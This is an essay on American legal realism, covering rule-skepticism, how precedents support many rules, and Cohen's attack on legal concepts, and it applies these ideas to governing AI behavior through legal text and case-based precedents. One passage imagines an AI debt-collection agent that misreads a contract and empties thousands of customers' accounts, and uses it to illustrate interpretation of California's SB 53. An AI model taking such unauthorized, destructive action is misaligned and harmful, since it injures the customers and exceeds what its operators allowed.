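# Rule-Skepticism in American Legal Realism and the Specification of AI Behavior by Legal Text

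## What the rule-skeptics claimed, and what it means to govern AI by legal text

American legal realism was a movement of lawyers, judges and law professors, strongest in the 1920s and 1930s, who studied what courts do and not only what they say. It developed mainly at the law schools of Columbia and Yale, and its members regarded the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. as their forerunner. They are best known for rule-skepticism, the claim that legal rules, honestly applied, often do not determine or explain how courts decide. This claim bears on artificial intelligence because some researchers and legislators favor legal specification, which means defining how an AI system should behave by reference to statutes, case law or legal doctrine. If the realists were right, even the whole text of the law may leave out much of what decides cases.

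### Statutes, precedents and formalism

A statute is a rule that a legislature has enacted in fixed words. A precedent is a decided case that later courts treat as authority, and its holding is the rule they cite it for. Most lawsuits start in a trial court, where a judge or jury hears witnesses and decides what happened. The losing side may then appeal to a higher court, which normally takes those facts as given and asks whether the trial court got the law right. Appeal judges usually publish their reasons, so legal scholars write mostly about appeal decisions.

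The realists argued against formalism, the view that judges decide mainly by applying legal rules and accepted legal reasoning to the facts. Brian Leiter (2010), in *Legal Formalism and Legal Realism*, divides formalism into two claims. The first is that legitimate legal reasons justify exactly one outcome, if not in every case then at least in a significant range of contested ones. The second is that a judge can therefore reach that outcome without drawing on morality or political philosophy. Leiter distinguishes this view from "Vulgar Formalism", the picture of judging as mechanical deduction, which he thinks nobody today defends.

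Scholars disagree about whether anyone held even the careful version. The legal scholar Brian Tamanaha collected statements by nineteenth-century judges and lawyers that sound thoroughly realist, and concluded that the formalist age was largely a myth. Etchemendy (2021), in *Legal Realism and Legal Reality*, maintains that the realists' opponents did believe the law fixed the answers. Leiter replies to Tamanaha that the history matters less than it seems to, because even if most lawyers of the period had been realists, that would not show how judges decide.

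### What judges respond to

Leiter (1997), in *Rethinking Legal Realism*, finds one descriptive claim in all the major realists, that judges "respond primarily to the stimulus of the facts". That is, judges decide by what seems fair on the facts and find the rule afterwards. Much of the evidence is testimony from members of the legal profession. James Kent, a leading New York judge of the early nineteenth century, wrote in a letter that he first mastered the facts and saw what justice required, and only then searched the authorities, where he almost always found principles to suit him. Joseph Hutcheson, a federal judge, admitted in 1929 that an intuitive sense of right and wrong in the particular case drove the decision. Karl Llewellyn, a Columbia professor and probably the most important of the realists, advised advocates to give the court a technical legal basis for the result but to win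 the case on the facts. Such testimony shows that some judges knowingly worked this way, but not how many.

The word "primarily" is important because no realist claimed that rules never matter, with the possible exception of Underhill Moore, who took behaviorist psychology more literally than the others. Llewellyn expressly denied it. He thought accepted rules had some influence on judges, and that researchers should determine that influence by observation, since a rule's wording might be a poor guide to it.

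Realists claim that judges respond to facts that no applicable rule makes relevant. Anything that influences a decision in this way is an extra-legal factor, such as sympathy for a party or a sense of what is fair in a trade. Merely showing that judges attend to facts does not support realism, because formalists expect them to do so. For example, a speed limit makes the driver's speed relevant, so a judge who applies the limit faithfully has to look at the speed.

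A group of New York sales cases, which Leiter takes from Llewellyn, illustrates the difference. Under the rule in those cases, a buyer who rejected a shipment and formally stated objections waived any left unstated. The courts applied this even to buyers who may not have known of the other defects, which seems harsh. Llewellyn examined the facts and found that in each of the harsh cases the market price had fallen and the buyer was trying to escape a bad bargain. The market price is irrelevant under the waiver rule. On Llewellyn's account, the judges wanted to hold buyers to their agreements and used the waiver rule to do so. A formalist can reply that the rule, taken literally, gives the same result whether prices fall or rise. To tell the two explanations apart, one would look for similar cases in which prices had held and the court let the buyer add a late objection.

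### Failing to justify and failing to explain

Rule-skepticism includes two claims that are easy to confuse, one about justification and one about causes. The first is that the accepted legal materials and methods often support more than one outcome, which is called indeterminacy. The second is that legal reasons are often not enough to explain why a judge decided as she did. Leiter's encyclopedia essay *Realismo jurídico estadounidense* (2015) attributes both claims to the realists.

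Leiter (1995), in *Legal Indeterminacy*, lists four components of the "materials and methods": the legitimate sources of law, the legitimate ways of deriving rules from those sources, the legitimate ways of sorting raw facts into legally significant ones, and the reasoning that takes rules and facts to a decision. The realists concentrated on how lawyers derive rules from sources. Llewellyn pointed out that courts accept both the maxim that a statute cannot go beyond its text and the maxim that a court may carry a statute beyond its text to achieve its purpose. If a judge may properly use either, a judge who applies legal method honestly can derive two different rules from one statute, though not just any rule. In its most plausible form, according to Leiter's *What is a realist theory of law?*, the thesis is that legal reasons narrow the range of possible decisions but leave more than one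 available.

An invented example shows how one of the two theses can be true without the other. Suppose a statute entitles a tenant to the return of a deposit on giving "thirty days' written notice". One tenant hands over a signed letter forty days ahead, and the landlord keeps the money anyway. The only result the law supports is repayment. The judge orders it, but out of dislike for the landlord, and would have done the same had the letter come only ten days ahead. The law fully justifies the decision but doesn't explain why the judge made it.

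Now suppose another tenant gives notice by text message, thirty-five days ahead. One judge could hold that the notice is valid because a text message is writing. Another could hold that it is invalid because the legislature wanted a formal record that both sides would keep, and a text message isn't one. Each could cite a respectable maxim. The judge who gets the case follows the wording, as she does with every statute, and would have ruled for the landlord if the statute had required a signed letter. Legal reasons therefore largely explain her ruling, even though they did not make it the only justifiable one.

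A judge's training or temperament may explain why she prefers wording to purpose, and the realists looked for explanations of this kind. But as Leiter notes in the encyclopedia essay, moving from "legal reasons do not explain the decision" to "legal reasons do not justify one decision" requires assuming that judges respond to the legal reasons that apply. That assumption fails when a judge is corrupt or incompetent, or rules out of dislike for landlords.

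How indeterminate the law is depends on what counts as law. The realists mostly assumed, without argument, that its sources were statutes and precedents. Ronald Dworkin, an American legal philosopher of the next generation, also counted moral and political principles as law, and on that view principles can settle many questions that statutes leave open. Leiter sides with the realists, partly because he doubts that there are objective moral facts. He also treats the legitimacy of an interpretation as a sociological matter, so that a reading is legitimate if other legal actors, above all judges, accept it. On this account, the amount of indeterminacy will differ between jurisdictions, and nobody could measure it by reading the statutes alone.

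A hard case may have no single right answer, or it may have one that nobody can identify. Etchemendy reads the realists' arguments as claims about what people can know. Leiter (2022) agrees, but thinks that our failure to know an answer can sometimes be a reason to doubt that it exists. The distinction may not matter much to a judge who has to rule by a deadline.

### Patterns or personalities

The realists disagreed about what determines judges' decisions when the rules do not. Llewellyn, Herman Oliphant and Max Radin thought that decisions fall into patterns that follow situation types, which are recurring sets of facts narrower than the official legal categories. Radin suggested that early in a case, a judge calls to mind a standard transaction familiar from life as a citizen and lawyer, and a sense of how such transactions ought to go. Llewellyn thought the strongest influence was judicial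 office itself, which shapes the people who hold it. Moore wanted to make the approach quantitative. In banking cases, he proposed to measure how far a bank had departed from ordinary local practice and to find the degree of deviation at which a court would rule against it.

These writers thought lawyers could write better rules, closer to the facts that courts respond to. But Leiter concedes that they did little more than hint at a psychological explanation of how judges decide. He reconstructs their argument as an inference that, because decisions show regularities the official rules do not account for, judges must share some background that produces those regularities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Legal Philosophy* adds that judgments of fairness and commercial norms may themselves leave more than one outcome open, in which case the explanation must also draw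 on facts about the judges, such as their class or socialization.

Jerome Frank went straight to the individual. Frank was a practicing lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, and he had read a good deal of Freud. In a 1931 article he set the conventional theory of judging beside his own, each as a formula:

- Conventional theory: rule × facts = decision
- Frank's theory: stimuli affecting the judge × personality of the judge = decision

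The multiplication sign is only a figure of speech. The point is that a different judge may produce a different decision when everything else stays the same. Take out the personality, Leiter remarks, and what remains is the claim that all the realists shared. Leave it in and prediction becomes very hard, since no lawyer can know enough about a judge's inner life. Frank's judge is not therefore free to do anything. On Leiter's reading the decision still has causes, but neither the judge nor the observer can see them. (The popular story that the realists thought a decision depends on the judge's breakfast has no source in any of them, according to Leiter.)

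Frank (1949) later drew the division differently in the preface to a new printing of *Law and the Modern Mind*. He called Llewellyn's group "rule skeptics". They distrusted the "paper rules" in judicial opinions but hoped to find "real rules" behind them, regularities in judges' behavior that would let lawyers predict decisions. Frank called himself a "fact skeptic". Fact skeptics shared the doubts about paper rules but held that most lawsuits not yet begun or tried would stay unpredictable however clear the rules became, because nobody can foresee what a trial court will take the facts to be.

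Frank's example of a clear rule is that cars must drive on the right side of the road. If two witnesses disagree about where the car was, a clear rule doesn't help decide who is right. Witnesses misperceive, forget and lie. The judge or jury may react unconsciously to a witness's deep voice or thick eyeglasses. An appeal seldom corrects such mistakes, since the higher court has only a printed record and usually accepts the trial court's version of the facts. Frank added that trial judges often find facts and apply rules together, in a single reaction to the case, rather than one after the other.

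Leiter objects that Frank's skepticism contradicts the experience of most lawyers, who would be out of business if they could not tell clients how a dispute was likely to end. The objection is fair against Frank's strongest claims but less so against his 1949 preface, where he grants that able lawyers guess right in most appeals, and also in trials where the parties agree on the facts. He denies that the same skill works before anyone knows which witness the court will believe. Much of Frank's quarrel with Llewellyn is about which courts to study. Frank and Leiter also classify the realists differently. Frank lists Radin as a fact-skeptic, while Leiter puts him among those who expected predictable patterns.

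Leiter's larger complaint is that Dworkin and many others misdescribe realism as the view that judges decide according to personal taste and then justify the result in legal language. He calls this the "Frankification" of the movement because it attributes Jerome Frank's extreme position to all the realists. Leiter offers a more moderate realism instead, and in *How to Cabin the Realist Indeterminacy Thesis* (2024) he still defends confining the claim of indeterminacy mostly to cases that reach appeal.

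Not everyone accepts the moderate version. Dagan (2018), in *The Real Legacy of American Legal Realism*, objects that Leiter understates the indeterminacy the realists found and wrongly reduces realism to a description of how judges decide. Priel (2025), by contrast, challenges the familiar account that the realists thought legal materials hardly constrain judges. H. L. A. Hart, the English legal philosopher, separately criticized the realists for confusing legal rules with predictions of what courts will do. If Leiter is right, a reader with only legal texts and methods should be able to answer most everyday questions but would need more to settle the disputes that higher courts hear, whereas on Dagan's view those texts and methods would fall short in easier cases too.

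### Giving a machine the law

A language model is a program that continues a given text. Developers first adjust billions of numbers inside the model until it is good at predicting the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of writing, which includes a great deal of law. They then train it on examples of good answers and on scores for its own answers, so that it gives high-scoring kinds of answers more often. Several companies also write principles of conduct for their models, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Developers can give the model these principles as instructions, train it on them, or have people or other models score its answers against them.

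Written principles change a model's behavior by changing the text it is given and which outputs earn a high score, whereas a computer simply executes an ordinary line of code. So a principle, like a legal rule, can justify an answer without explaining why it was given. The principle may support exactly one answer, and the model may give that answer because of a different regularity in its training, much as the judge in the example had the right tenant repaid for the wrong reason.

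Under legal specification, law supplies some or all of the principles. Some proposals would have AI agents refuse any instruction to break the law. Legislators have also begun to describe machine conduct in terms from human law. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. The act's definition covers the risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than fifty people or to over a billion dollars in property damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the act lists, which include conduct without meaningful human oversight that, had a human committed it, "would constitute the crime of murder, assault, extortion, or theft".

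The duties fall on the developer, and the clause does not instruct a model, but it identifies a class of AI behavior by reference to crimes that earlier legislators defined for people. Those definitions are hard to apply to a model because conduct alone is not enough for murder or theft. In California, murder generally requires malice, and theft requires an intent to take what belongs to someone else. Whoever applies the clause has to imagine a human doing what the model did, and then decide what that human had in mind.

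Suppose an AI agent assigned to collect a company's debts misreads a contract as permission and empties thousands of customers' accounts, causing losses above the billion-dollar threshold. A person who honestly believed they had permission would ordinarily not be guilty of theft, but the clause's wording doesn't settle whether the imagined human shares the model's mistake. One reader could say yes, because the clause changes only the actor, not the conduct. Another could say no, because the clause exists to catch dangerous behavior, and a model's misunderstanding makes it no safer. A developer, an official or a court would have to choose, and a realist would expect the size of the loss to influence the choice beyond the role the statute gives it. For a lawsuit or a model, then, one can ask what was in the text, what settled the matter and who supplied it. One can also ask what an AI with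 only the text would have to supply for itself.

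## How one decided case can stand for many different rules

American and English courts follow earlier decisions under a doctrine called stare decisis, Latin for "to stand by decisions". Herman Oliphant, then a law professor at Columbia, made it the subject of his 1927 presidential address to the Association of American Law Schools, published the next year as "A Return to Stare Decisis". Lawyers had long argued about whether courts should follow precedents, but Oliphant thought they had paid too little attention to what a precedent is. No two cases have exactly the same facts, so a court can follow an earlier decision only by placing both cases in some larger group. Usually, many different groups would contain both.

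### The father and the broken engagement

Oliphant imagined a woman who has promised to marry a man, and whose father persuades her not to. Assume that the father is not liable to the disappointed man. 菊地 (2021), in *実践としてのリーガル・リアリズム* ("Legal Realism as Practice"), sets out six rules that Oliphant drew from this single result. In paraphrase:

1. A father may persuade his daughter to break a promise to marry.
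2. Either parent may persuade a daughter to break a promise to marry.
3. Either parent may persuade a daughter or a son to break a promise to marry.
4. Anyone may persuade another person to break a promise to marry.
5. Either parent may persuade a daughter or a son to break any promise.
6. Anyone may persuade another person to break any promise.

Here, "may" means that the person harmed by the broken promise cannot recover damages from the persuader. The rules state the holding at different levels of generality. Rules 4 and 5 both broaden rule 3, but one covers more persuaders and the other covers more kinds of promise, so the rules do not quite form a single sequence from narrow to broad. Three invented later cases show the effect of these differences. "Yes" means that the rule protects the persuader.

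| Rule | A mother talks her son out of an engagement | A friend talks a woman out of an engagement | A mother talks her son out of a job he has agreed to take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | No | No |
| 2 | No | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means that the father's case doesn't protect the persuader, and other law decides whether the persuader loses. If persuading someone to break a contract is ordinarily a wrong, the mother in the last column wins under rule 5 and loses under rule 4, although both rules fit the father's case.

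Oliphant compared a precedent to an object in the middle of a vast, empty stadium. How it looks depends on the viewer's distance and angle, and both judges and students must choose a seat. He did not think logic could settle that choice. Deduction and induction suggest competing analogies, and a court must then rely on practical considerations or chance.

It is unclear which of the six rules binds the court because the methods of reading a case conflict, as do the two maxims about reading statutes. The wording is clear enough that everyone agrees the defendant was a father and the promise was a promise to marry, and a lawyer could apply any of the six rules to most new cases without hesitation. More careful drafting therefore wouldn't help. Because the uncertainty comes from conflicting legal methods, this is a lawyer's argument, unlike Saul Kripke's later philosophical puzzle about how any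 set of examples fits endlessly many rules. The lawyer has to show that courts accept the competing methods, and a list of possible rules is not enough to show this.

### Llewellyn's seven relations

Llewellyn (1938), in *The Rule of Law in Our Case-Law of Contract*, supplied much of what was missing. With a statute, he noted, lawyers at least know what the words are. A rule of case law rarely has a fixed wording, and a judge may phrase it several ways in one opinion. In *Jones v. Just*, an English case of 1868 about goods sold while still at sea, he counted at least four versions of "the rule", with widely differing implications. He then listed seven relations between a precedent and its rule, all of which he thought judicial practice had established as correct:

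1. The rule is the ground on which the court expressly chose to rest its decision.
2. The rule is broad enough to include a general theory laid down in the opinion, such as that a company director is "a trustee".
3. The rule is any principle necessary to the decision, even if the court never stated it.
4. The rule goes no further than the decision required, whatever ground the court gave.
5. The rule is what a later court or a legal encyclopedia has said it is, accurately or not.
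6. The rule is anything the court said, even in passing.
7. Nothing can be the rule unless somebody has put it in quotable words.

An invented opinion in the father's case can illustrate these relations. The judge writes that a parent may guide a child in any serious decision, and adds that a well-meaning friend could have done the same. Under the first relation, the holding concerns parents and serious decisions, which is close to Oliphant's rule 5 and would probably protect the mother who objects to her son's job. Under the fourth, the decision required only a rule about fathers, daughters and engagements, which doesn't protect the mother. Under the sixth, the rule also covers the friend. If an encyclopedia summarizes the case as "no liability for interfering with an engagement", the fifth relation yields rule 4, even though the judge said nothing so broad.

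Llewellyn expected readers to call the last three relations bad law. He answered that lawyers search desperately for quotable language when they write briefs, and that courts do cite encyclopedias for "the rule", especially when judges are short of time or books. His footnotes give an example or two for most of the other relations, which shows that reputable courts used them but not how often.

The third and fourth relations both depend on what "necessary" means. Lawyers call a statement that was not necessary to a case's outcome a dictum, and it does not bind later courts. But Hardisty (1979), in *Reflections On Stare Decisis*, points out that a court could always have justified its result by some other rule, often a narrower one. In that sense no stated rule is ever necessary, and a later judge can dismiss any unwelcome rule as a dictum while claiming to respect precedent. According to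 Tyler (2020), in *The Adjudicative Model of Precedent*, most courts use the necessity test, but several state courts and one federal court of appeals count as a holding any ruling that expressly resolves an issue in the case. The same opinion could therefore contain more binding law in one court than in another.

In *The Bramble Bush*, his 1930 lectures to beginning law students, Llewellyn had grouped the methods into two. Under the strict method, a lawyer confines a precedent to its facts and the point the court had to decide. Llewellyn joked that a strict enough reader could limit a rule to red-headed people named Walpole in pale magenta Buicks. Under the loose method, a lawyer treats whatever the court said as authority, including remarks about cases that were not before it. Courts use the strict method on precedents they want to be rid of and the loose method on those they want to use,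 and both are respectable. Llewellyn's 1938 footnotes include a New York example. A judge welcomed some remarks in a 1921 decision, *Harris v. Shorall*, and relied on them later that year. By 1925 the remarks had become unwelcome, and the state's highest court whittled them away.

A court can even keep a precedent's result while discarding its rule. In 1927 the US Supreme Court ruled against a driver hit by a train at a crossing, and declared that a driver who cannot otherwise be sure that no train is near must stop and get out to look. Seven years later, in *Pokora v. Wabash Railway*, it dropped that requirement for a driver who had stopped and listened from the seat of a truck. The court called the earlier result correct and did not say it was overruling anything. Hardisty also gives an example in which the court departed from earlier results without rejecting their rules. The court had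 repeatedly upheld death sentences against other constitutional challenges. In *Furman v. Georgia* (1972), it decided that the ban on cruel and unusual punishment at least partly outlawed the death penalty. No justice described this as overruling the earlier decisions, because none of the earlier opinions had considered the question. On Hardisty's account, a court can claim to be following precedent if it keeps to either the rule or the result.

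### Where the limits come from

No competent lawyer would take all six of Oliphant's rules equally seriously. Rule 6 would abolish liability for persuading people to break their contracts, but English judges had recognized that liability in 1853 in *Lumley v Gye*, where a theater manager lured a singer away from a rival. However narrowly anyone reads that case, its result contradicts rule 6, so the texts alone are enough to exclude the rule. But the case does not settle whether rule 4 or rule 5 is correct, and on its own it doesn't exclude a rule that anyone may interfere with any promise except a promise to sing. Lawyers dismiss that rule because they know that singing is irrelevant. Llewellyn allowed for both kinds of limit, those found in the texts and those that depend on lawyers' judgment. Citing Oliphant, he wrote that only a later case rejecting a generalization, or "present horse-sense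 in foreseeing such refusal", could guide a choice among the possibilities.

Courts also give reasons, and a reason can rule out whole ways of generalizing from a case. If the judge excused the father because parents are responsible for their children's welfare, a friend can't claim the same protection. If the judge thought people should be free to leave an engagement and to take advice about it, the friend has a good claim, but the mother who interferes with a job does not. But the court's own statement may be a poor guide. *Ratio Decidendi and Rules of Law*, an article in the *Canadian Bar Review*, considers four objections to treating the judge's stated rule as the holding: the opinion may contain no rule, the rule may be too wide, it may be too narrow, or the judges on an appeal court may state unrelated rules.

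Where an opinion does state a clear rule, later courts often follow it. In *Argersinger v. Hamlin* (1972), the Supreme Court considered the case of a man who was tried without a lawyer and sentenced to ninety days in jail for carrying a concealed weapon. It held that no one may be imprisoned for any offense without a lawyer at trial, unless they have knowingly given up the right to one. A strict reader could have limited this holding to weapons charges or ninety-day sentences. Hardisty searched the reported cases and found no court that had distinguished the case on its facts to imprison an unrepresented defendant. Reported cases do not capture everything trial courts do, but this is still good evidence that a court can fix the level of generality by writing plainly.

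Hardisty ranks opinions by how tightly they restrict later courts. A result with no opinion restricts them least, and an opinion restricts them most when it announces a narrow rule with the word "hold", gives reasons for it, applies it to the facts and states no competing rule. Judges often aim for something in between to leave room for cases they have not foreseen, so part of the freedom that Llewellyn described exists because courts chose to leave it. The reasons for following a tightly written rule come largely from outside the opinion. People rely on announced rules, and courts want like cases to come out alike.

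English practice also suggests that judges cannot always find a convenient reading of a precedent. In *Case Law in England and America*, Goodhart (1930) examined a 1926 volume of English reports and found that in six of its 53 cases, at least one judge remarked that the decision might have been different without a binding precedent. One of these judges, Lord Justice Atkin, dismissed an appeal solely because he could not distinguish an earlier case. But precedents could be hard to interpret even when judges followed them strictly. In 1928 the House of Lords, then the highest English court, spent almost fifty pages working out what one of its own 1877 decisions had held.

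Goodhart's method for finding a holding was to identify the facts that the earlier judge treated as material and connect them to the result. Lücke considers this the best explanation of holdings so far but thinks "facts" is ambiguous. It could mean the actual facts of the precedent, which later courts compare with new ones by analogy, or classes of facts, which they apply like a rule. Lücke prefers the first reading. In Oliphant's example, everyone may agree that the defendant's relationship to the woman was material but disagree about whether the material fact is that he was her father, her parent or a member of her family.

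Oliphant thought that an older legal system had settled such questions by its procedure. A medieval English plaintiff needed a writ, a set form for starting a particular kind of lawsuit. 菊地 notes that there were about sixty kinds in the mid-thirteenth century and more than 2,500 by the fifteenth, so even a sweeping statement by a judge applied only within a narrow class of disputes. Nineteenth-century reformers merged the forms, and most American states reduced them to one. Oliphant complained that courts then began to follow what earlier judges had said instead of what they had done. He proposed rebuilding narrow categories from types of situation, as in his cases on promises not to compete. Goodhart was unimpressed and compared this to Rousseau's call for a return to a law of nature that had existed only in Rousseau's imagination.

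A more recent theory tries to avoid relying on a single correct level. Capps (2026) argues in *The Holistic Theory of Precedent* that even if a precedent stands only for one judgment between two parties, later courts must assume that the judgment was correct and adjust their other beliefs to fit. This gives the father's case some force without requiring anyone to pick a rule from the list. But how judges should adjust depends on what they already believe. A judge who thinks the law should protect family advice will find it natural to extend the case to jobs, while one who thinks engagements are unlike business contracts will extend it to friends.

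Llewellyn called the correct doctrinal possibilities "hydra-headed, in the most settled field", but added that the probabilities "move within a much narrower range" and guide lawyers and courts. He thought the range was narrower because courts react to new cases in fairly predictable ways, which lawyers know "in our fingers", and not because doctrine is fixed. *Argersinger* suggests that he underestimated how much clearly written rules also narrow it. But he seems right about an opinion like the one in the father's case, where the texts exclude some readings and professional training excludes many more.

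### Steering a model by decided examples

Some AI researchers hope to guide models with past decisions as well as written principles. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) compares a model's training data to a judge's precedents, since both provide patterns to extend to new situations. He notes that in both settings several extensions may fit equally well. He cites two projects by University of Washington researchers, Case Repositories and Case Law Grounding, that draw on the law's case-based reasoning. Broadly, people decide how to handle a set of example requests, and the model then treats those decisions as precedents.

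Suppose the stock contains a request from a woman who wants to get into her dead father's email account to settle his affairs, and the reviewers decided that the model should help. Then a man asks to get into the account of his mother, who is alive but has severe dementia, and an unrelated lawyer asks to get into a dead client's account to settle the estate. If the stored case stands for helping close family when the account holder cannot act, the model should help the man but has no precedent for helping the lawyer. If it stands for helping whoever is settling a dead person's affairs, the model should help the lawyer but has no precedent for helping the man.

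A system of this kind must find the relevant past cases. One common technique, embedding, turns each text into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar numbers, and the software retrieves the nearest ones. It would probably retrieve the daughter's case for both new requests, because all three are about getting into someone else's email. The model still couldn't tell from this which feature of the daughter's case had persuaded the reviewers. Designers could have experts label the features that matter, such as kinship or the death of the account holder. The experts would then be choosing which features can be used to extend a precedent, though they would still have to decide how far to extend it. Or the designers could let a language model judge which cases are alike, and its earlier training would determine the answer.

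A stored verdict with no explanation belongs at the loose end of Hardisty's scale. Reviewers could tighten it by recording a reason and a narrow rule, as the court did in *Argersinger*. They could also add contrasting decisions. For example, a refusal to help a nephew who is merely curious about his late uncle's messages would exclude the rule that relatives of the dead may always have access. Neither step guarantees that the model will generalize as the reviewers intended. They could test this by asking the model to state the holding of a stored case, then giving it new requests on which the possible rules give different results, and checking whether its decisions match the holding it stated. A mismatch would resemble the gap the realists saw between the rule in a court's opinion and the rule that fits its decisions.

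A model trained on a large body of law has an advantage over someone who reads only the father's case. Its training text includes later decisions, briefs and commentary, which record many of the readings that lawyers accepted or rejected, so it may pick up much of what Llewellyn said lawyers know in their fingers. For requests like the ones about email accounts, far fewer later decisions are on record. More of the narrowing that generations of judges did for the common law therefore has to come from the reviewers who write the reasons, the designers who define similarity and the model's earlier training.

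## Where is a corporation? The attack on reasoning from legal concepts

Oliphant and Llewellyn showed how hard it can be to say which rule a precedent stands for. But even when everyone agrees on the rule, it may depend on a word that nobody can apply just by looking at the facts. In the early twentieth century, for example, New York's courts had power over a company from another state only if it was present in New York. A company has no body, so a judge had to decide what it meant for a company to be present.

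### Eleven desks in the Equitable Building

The best-known case is the New York Court of Appeals' *Tauza v. Susquehanna Coal Co.* (1917). George Tauza, a New York resident, sued a Pennsylvania coal company whose main office was in Philadelphia. The summons was served on Walter Peterson, the sales agent in charge of the company's suite in New York City's Equitable Building. The company asked the courts to set aside the service, arguing that it was not "doing business" in the state, as the procedural code required.

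Peterson had eight salesmen, eleven desks and a sign on the door with the company's name and his own. But his staff could only solicit orders, which needed approval from Philadelphia. Customers paid the treasurer in Philadelphia, the coal came from yards in Pennsylvania, and the New York bank account covered only salaries and petty cash.

Benjamin Cardozo, who later joined the US Supreme Court, wrote for a unanimous court that the suit could go ahead because the office regularly obtained orders and the company regularly shipped coal to fill them. He compared two Supreme Court cases. In one, Kentucky's courts had power over a harvester company whose traveling salesmen had no office in the state. In the other, Pennsylvania's courts had no power over a railroad whose agent there solicited orders for tickets that passengers used in Illinois, since the agent's work brought nothing into Pennsylvania.

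Cardozo conceded that there was "no precise test" of how much business was enough. A company had to do enough "to enable us to say that the corporation is here". Once it was there, it had to answer any suit, even one unrelated to its New York business. Cardozo did not say what Tauza was suing about.

The company cited earlier decisions that firms in a similar position were not doing business in New York. Cardozo replied that those decisions interpreted licensing statutes, which could shut a company out of the state, and that courts read such statutes narrowly to avoid interfering with interstate trade. So the same office could count as "doing business" for one purpose and not for another.

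### Cohen's charge

Felix Cohen, a lawyer at the US Department of the Interior who also had a doctorate in philosophy, opened his attack on legal concepts with this case. He argued that anyone can count a company's desks, but no observation will show where the company is when one state has chartered it and its agents work in another. He compared the question to asking how many angels can stand on the point of a needle. In his view, the court had "thingified" the corporation by treating it as something that travels between states as people do. Hasnas (2010) quotes the attack at length in *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?*

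Cohen would have asked how companies choose the state where they incorporate, how hard it is for an injured person to sue them there, and what it costs a company with good lawyers to defend itself in many places. The judge would then have to decide who ought to bear the burden, which is a political or ethical judgment.

This is a little unfair to Cardozo, who did look closely at the facts and explained the licensing cases by their purpose. But he gave no comparable purpose for the rule about lawsuits. His reason for making a company with a branch office defend a suit that had nothing to do with the branch was that the company was there. Two judges could agree on every fact about the office and still disagree about whether the company was "here", because one worried mainly about the plaintiff's travel costs and the other about witnesses and records in Philadelphia.

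### A soap name and a circle

Another of Cohen's examples makes the problem easier to see. Cohen (1935), in *Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach*, describes how courts had come to protect trade names even where no shopper was likely to confuse two products. Take "Palmolive", a brand of soap. The argument ran roughly like this:

1. By advertising or good quality, a firm has made buyers respond to the name.
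2. The firm has therefore created a thing of value.
3. A thing of value is property.
4. Courts protect property, so they should stop rivals from using the name.

The problem is in the second step. If every soap maker is allowed to print "Palmolive" on its wrappers, the name is worth no more to any one firm than a convenient bar shape. Most of its value to a single firm depends on the legal protection that the argument is supposed to justify.

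Courts in one state might always have protected such names, while courts in another never have. A name would be valuable in the first state, so a judge there would find property and protect it. It would be worth little in the second, so a judge there would find no property and leave it unprotected. Both judges would have reasoned correctly from their premises, but neither would have a reason to prefer one practice to the other.

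The older justification for trade-name law did not have this defect. It held that sellers should not pass off inferior goods under misleading labels, and shoppers can be confused whether or not a court will intervene. Cohen thought that judges applying the property theory were creating wealth and distributing it while describing themselves as recognizing something that already existed. That might still be good policy, but to find out, a court would have to ask whether there are plenty of equally attractive words for soap, whether firms need the reward, and whether brand names help people buy wisely or help sellers lower the quality of the goods unnoticed.

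Cohen proposed to define legal concepts by their effects on decisions. Under this definition, the meaning of "Is there a contract?" depends on who is asking. A lawyer advising a client is asking the factual question of what courts will do. A judge writing an opinion is asking the ethical question of what courts ought to do in such cases, since she is not trying to predict her own decision.

Cohen's proposal shows that the court in *Tauza* had a choice to make, but doesn't settle which way it should go. Past decisions about traveling salesmen can be described in several ways, just as the father's case fitted several rules, and Cohen lists considerations without weighting them. A company deciding whether to rent an office in New York would also want to know, before anyone sues, whether the office would expose it to suit there.

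### What concepts are good for

Walter Kennedy, a law professor at Fordham, reversed Cohen's title in *Functional Nonsense and the Transcendental Approach* (1936). Cohen replied by letter, and Kennedy returned to the subject in *More Functional Nonsense* (1937). In *Realism, What Next?* (1938), Kennedy criticized the realists more broadly and accused the more extreme of them of treating principles and reason as mere symbols that hide the forces actually at work. His main target was Thurman Arnold of Yale, who had restated the motto on New York's main post office, about couriers whom neither snow nor rain can stop, as a notice that mail will arrive even in winter. Kennedy thought such restatements left out what symbols do for people, and noted that Arnold himself expected postal workers' morale to suffer if the motto were removed.

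The complaint mostly fails against Felix Cohen. He wanted judges to state their ethical principles openly, so he was not rejecting principle. Defending a symbol for its effect on morale is also a functional defense. Morris R. Cohen, Felix's father and a prominent philosopher, made a stronger point in *On Absolutisms in Legal Thought* (1936). He granted that lawyers had grossly abused concepts such as rights and titles, but warned that nobody could give an intelligible account of the law without concepts.

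The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross agreed with Cohen that a word like "ownership" names nothing, but he still thought it useful. Brożek's *On tû-tû* describes the imaginary tribe Ross used to explain what some of these concepts do. In this tribe, anyone who meets his mother-in-law, kills a totem animal or eats the chief's food becomes "tû-tû". Anyone who is tû-tû must undergo purification and is unfit for combat and hunting.

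Ross asked what "tû-tû" refers to. If it means having done one of the three forbidden things, then "whoever eats the chief's food is tû-tû" is a tautology. If it means being subject to purification, then "whoever is tû-tû must undergo purification" is a tautology. If it means one thing in the first sentence and another in the second, then together they don't imply that a person who ate the food needs purifying. Ross concluded that the word refers to nothing and only connects conditions to consequences.

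Linking conditions to consequences through a single word reduces the number of rules needed. Three conditions and three consequences take six rules with the word and nine without it. In general, *m* conditions and *n* consequences take *m* + *n* rules instead of *m* × *n*. If there were twenty ways to become an owner and twenty things an owner may do, the word "owner" would reduce 400 rules to 40.

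Brożek rejects Ross's claim that words like "tû-tû" refer to nothing, because the same argument would prove that "food" refers to nothing once a rule requires people to share food. He also thinks Ross understated how useful such words are. Suppose someone kills an animal that is not a totem but is the only source of the chief's meat. No rule covers this, but elders who have the concept of tû-tû can see that it resembles two cases that are covered. Likewise, a legislature can model intellectual property on ownership instead of starting from nothing.

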